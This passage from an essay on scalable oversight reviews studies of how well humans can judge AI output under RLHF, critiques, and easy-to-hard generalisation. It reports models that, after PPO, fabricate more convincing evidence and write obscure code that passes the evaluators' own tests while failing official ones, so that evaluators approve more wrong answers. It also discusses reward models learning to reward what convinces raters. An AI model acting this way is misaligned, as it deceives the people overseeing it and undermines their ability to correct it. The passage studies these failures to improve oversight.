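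| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so the increase can't come from a change in which problems it got wrong. Evaluators also spent at least as much time on the answers written after PPO. After PPO, the reading model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators tried. In one example, its program passed only 26.8% of the official tests,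 while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but had a mistake that was easy to spot.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, more answers were correct and the wrong ones misled evaluators far less often. PPO used fresh samples and penalized bad answers in both cases, so those features weren't enough without an accurate reward.

The experiment also raises a doubt about the first step of the argument, because InstructGPT's 73.4% win rate measured raters' preferences. Anyone who measured only approval in this experiment would have concluded that RLHF had worked. The early gains were probably more real than the gains in this experiment, at least for summaries of short Reddit posts, which raters could check fairly easily.

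The models were small, and the evaluators were in a hurry. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so the questions weren't beyond human judgment. The experiment shows that RLHF can exploit hurried evaluators, but it doesn't show how well careful experts would judge the same answers.

### Helping the judge

If judgment is the limit, developers should try to improve it. A model can point out flaws to the judge (critiques), or two models can argue opposite sides in front of the judge (debate). The judge can also assess a large piece of work in smaller parts (decomposition), as labelers did in the book-summarization study.

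In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's critiques help people find flaws in summaries. They used SFT to train a model both to summarize and to critique summaries. Some labelers saw eight of the model's critiques while they looked for flaws, and others worked alone. To create a test with known answers, labelers also wrote summaries and hid a flaw in each. Labelers who saw critiques found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't.

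The people who had planted the flaws considered 71% of the assisted labelers' critiques valid, about the same as the 73% for unassisted labelers, so the assisted labelers weren't just accepting whatever the model wrote. Assistance also led labelers to find fault with 78% of the model's ordinary summaries instead of 54%, and lowered their average rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. The unaided ratings that RLHF often relies on may therefore be too generous.

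But assisted labelers still missed more than half of the planted flaws, in a task that took them about ten minutes at most. The critic also hadn't been trained with reinforcement learning. If developers trained a critic to win labelers' approval, it might learn to write convincing critiques instead of correct ones.

A critic may also be unable to explain a flaw that it can detect. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having the model write two answers and comparing two ways of picking the better one. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer had a flaw. The second used its written critiques, after a person had judged whether they were valid and how serious the flaws were. On summaries, the estimates led to better choices than the critiques did, and this gap didn't shrink in larger models. The estimates also worked better on logic puzzles, but the critiques worked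 better on addition and reading comprehension.

Where the gap exists, a person who relies on critiques may miss problems that the model can detect. But the model may know less than the gap suggests, because it could be relying on clues such as a careless labeler's writing style without identifying any particular flaw.

There is less evidence here for the other forms of help. Saunders and colleagues say earlier debate experiments with human debaters had mixed results. Wen and colleagues say most studies of assistance haven't tested it on subtle, misleading errors. Some tasks may also have no easier part to check. For example, to judge a plan for dealing with climate change, a person may have to answer hard economic questions, which may depend on climate predictions.

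### Work that experts find hard to judge

AI models could also do some of the judging. In August 2026, *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs, while other researchers would match them an estimated 77% of the time. All the other models scored within the range expected from guessing, as did Fable 5 when it reasoned only briefly (48%).

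The researchers found the task hard too. Their first judgments agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments they were highly confident in after discussing the proposals with a colleague. It reached 77% only after Baig and colleagues also dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than two points out of five and included comparisons between proposals on different questions. So most pairs of proposals are probably harder to judge than the ones in the test.

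The models had no discussion stage, so the comparison may understate how well they could perform with similar help. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on 18 pairs of proposals that shared the same question. Nobody knows which proposals would have led to better research, so a model that disagreed with the researchers could occasionally have been right.

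AI models do much better at research when they can measure the results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on AI research problems, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts, using computing time an estimated 2.3 times as efficiently (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two tests used different models and tasks, but together they suggest that AI may outperform people at research with measurable results before it can help them judge research without such results, where they need help most.

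### If the cause was how the model trained

Fresh samples and practice at recovering from mistakes affect how well a model learns from guidance, but someone still has to provide the guidance. If these two factors caused most of RLHF's advantage, a good demonstrator or teacher could have supplied much of that advantage, as on-policy distillation suggests. RLHF's past success would then be weak evidence of how well people can oversee AI.

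This would make it hard to supervise systems that outperform people, because on-policy distillation needs a teacher that is better than the student. When Li and colleagues distilled an improved model toward weaker teachers, the model lost roughly what it had gained. If people can't demonstrate or recognize better work than a model already does, training it on fresher samples of its own output won't solve the problem.

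Learning from bad answers is more promising. Geng and colleagues train a model on ranked answers from weaker models. If their method also works with human raters, people might improve a model by judging simpler or worse work, even when the model's own work is too hard for them to judge. This would support the hopeful conclusion without assuming that people judge better than they write.

### If the cause was a simple rule

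If RLHF outperforms supervised fine-tuning because reward models learn simple rules from fewer comparisons than policies need, people could supervise hard tasks by judging only easy ones. This would require the rules learned on easy cases to hold on hard ones too.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested this with competition mathematics. They trained reward models to score solutions step by step, using only problems from the three easiest of five levels. They then used these reward models on the two hardest levels, without any solutions or answers to those problems. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter model:

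| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on easy problems | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| PPO on easy problems, rewarding correct answers | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| PPO on all problems, with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Repeated DPO on easy problems, with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Repeated DPO on all problems, with the reward model | 49.6% | 10.7% |

PPO with the reward model raised accuracy by 9.7 points on easy problems but only 1.1 points on hard ones, or about three more problems out of 262. When DPO training included hard problems, accuracy on them fell. In another set of runs, with different training solutions, PPO raised accuracy on hard problems from 12.2% to 14.9%. Most of that gain also appeared when PPO used only easy problems and rewarded correct answers.

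The reward models were more useful for choosing among finished solutions. Sun and colleagues took a weighted vote among the answers from sampled solutions, giving more weight to solutions that scored higher. This beat ordinary majority voting, especially on hard problems. In a similar test on code, a reward model trained on introductory problems chose one of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. This raised the share of interview-level problems solved to 10.7%, from 3.3% with a single program.

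This is good evidence that a scoring rule can transfer to somewhat harder problems of the same kind. But imitation transferred fairly well too. A 34-billion-parameter model solved 32.2% of all the problems when fine-tuned only on easy solutions, and 35.4% when fine-tuned on solutions from every level. Transfer to different kinds of work may be much harder. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on mathematics did no better than chance on chat and code.

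A reward model can also learn the wrong simple rule. If raters judge every easy case correctly, "the answer is right" and "the answer convinces a rater" fit their comparisons equally well. More easy comparisons can't show which rule the reward model has learned, but the two rules give different results on hard cases where raters make mistakes. If raters make even a few consistent mistakes on easy cases, "the answer convinces a rater" fits better. Sun and colleagues could detect failures because they had the answers to the hard problems, which a developer working on problems with no known answers could not do.

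### If the cause was cheap labels

If RLHF won mainly because comparisons were cheaper than demonstrations, developers might hope to supervise harder work by buying more comparisons. More comparisons help with random mistakes, which cancel out over many labels, but not with mistakes that most raters share. If a made-up statistic has an independent 60% chance of fooling each rater, a majority of 11 raters will approve the false answer about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

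Training a reward model on more of these labels would make it more confident in the wrong preference. The money would be better spent on giving fewer raters more time, expertise or assistance.

### Do judges only need to beat chance?

Optimists can accept most of this and still believe that people can supervise more capable systems. A judge doesn't have to be very accurate, because training combines many judgments. Random errors slow training without changing its average direction, and Dash and colleagues improved a model with a judge that was right 57% of the time. As the work gets harder, each generation of models could help people judge the next, keeping their accuracy above chance. Saunders and colleagues found some support for this hope. Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticize, but their ability to criticize their own summaries improved faster.

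But judges have to stay above chance on the answers that training produces, not just on the answers it starts with. In the first of Wen and colleagues' three experiments, evaluators were right 57.1% of the time before PPO, almost exactly as often as Dash and colleagues' judge. After PPO, they were right 41.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. They stayed above 50% in the other two experiments, but only just for the reading questions.

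Developers could pay experts to take their time checking a small sample of answers throughout training. If ordinary raters' approval kept rising but the experts found no improvement, the developers would know to stop training or give the raters more help. This check works only while experts can find the right answer.

It is also unclear whether assistance would produce better models. Even if it helps judges find more flaws, the model could learn to make mistakes that assisted judges miss. Saunders and colleagues left training on assisted judgments for future work. A good test would repeat the reading experiment, training some reward models on judgments people made with critiques and others on judgments made without them, then measure how many of the resulting answers were correct.
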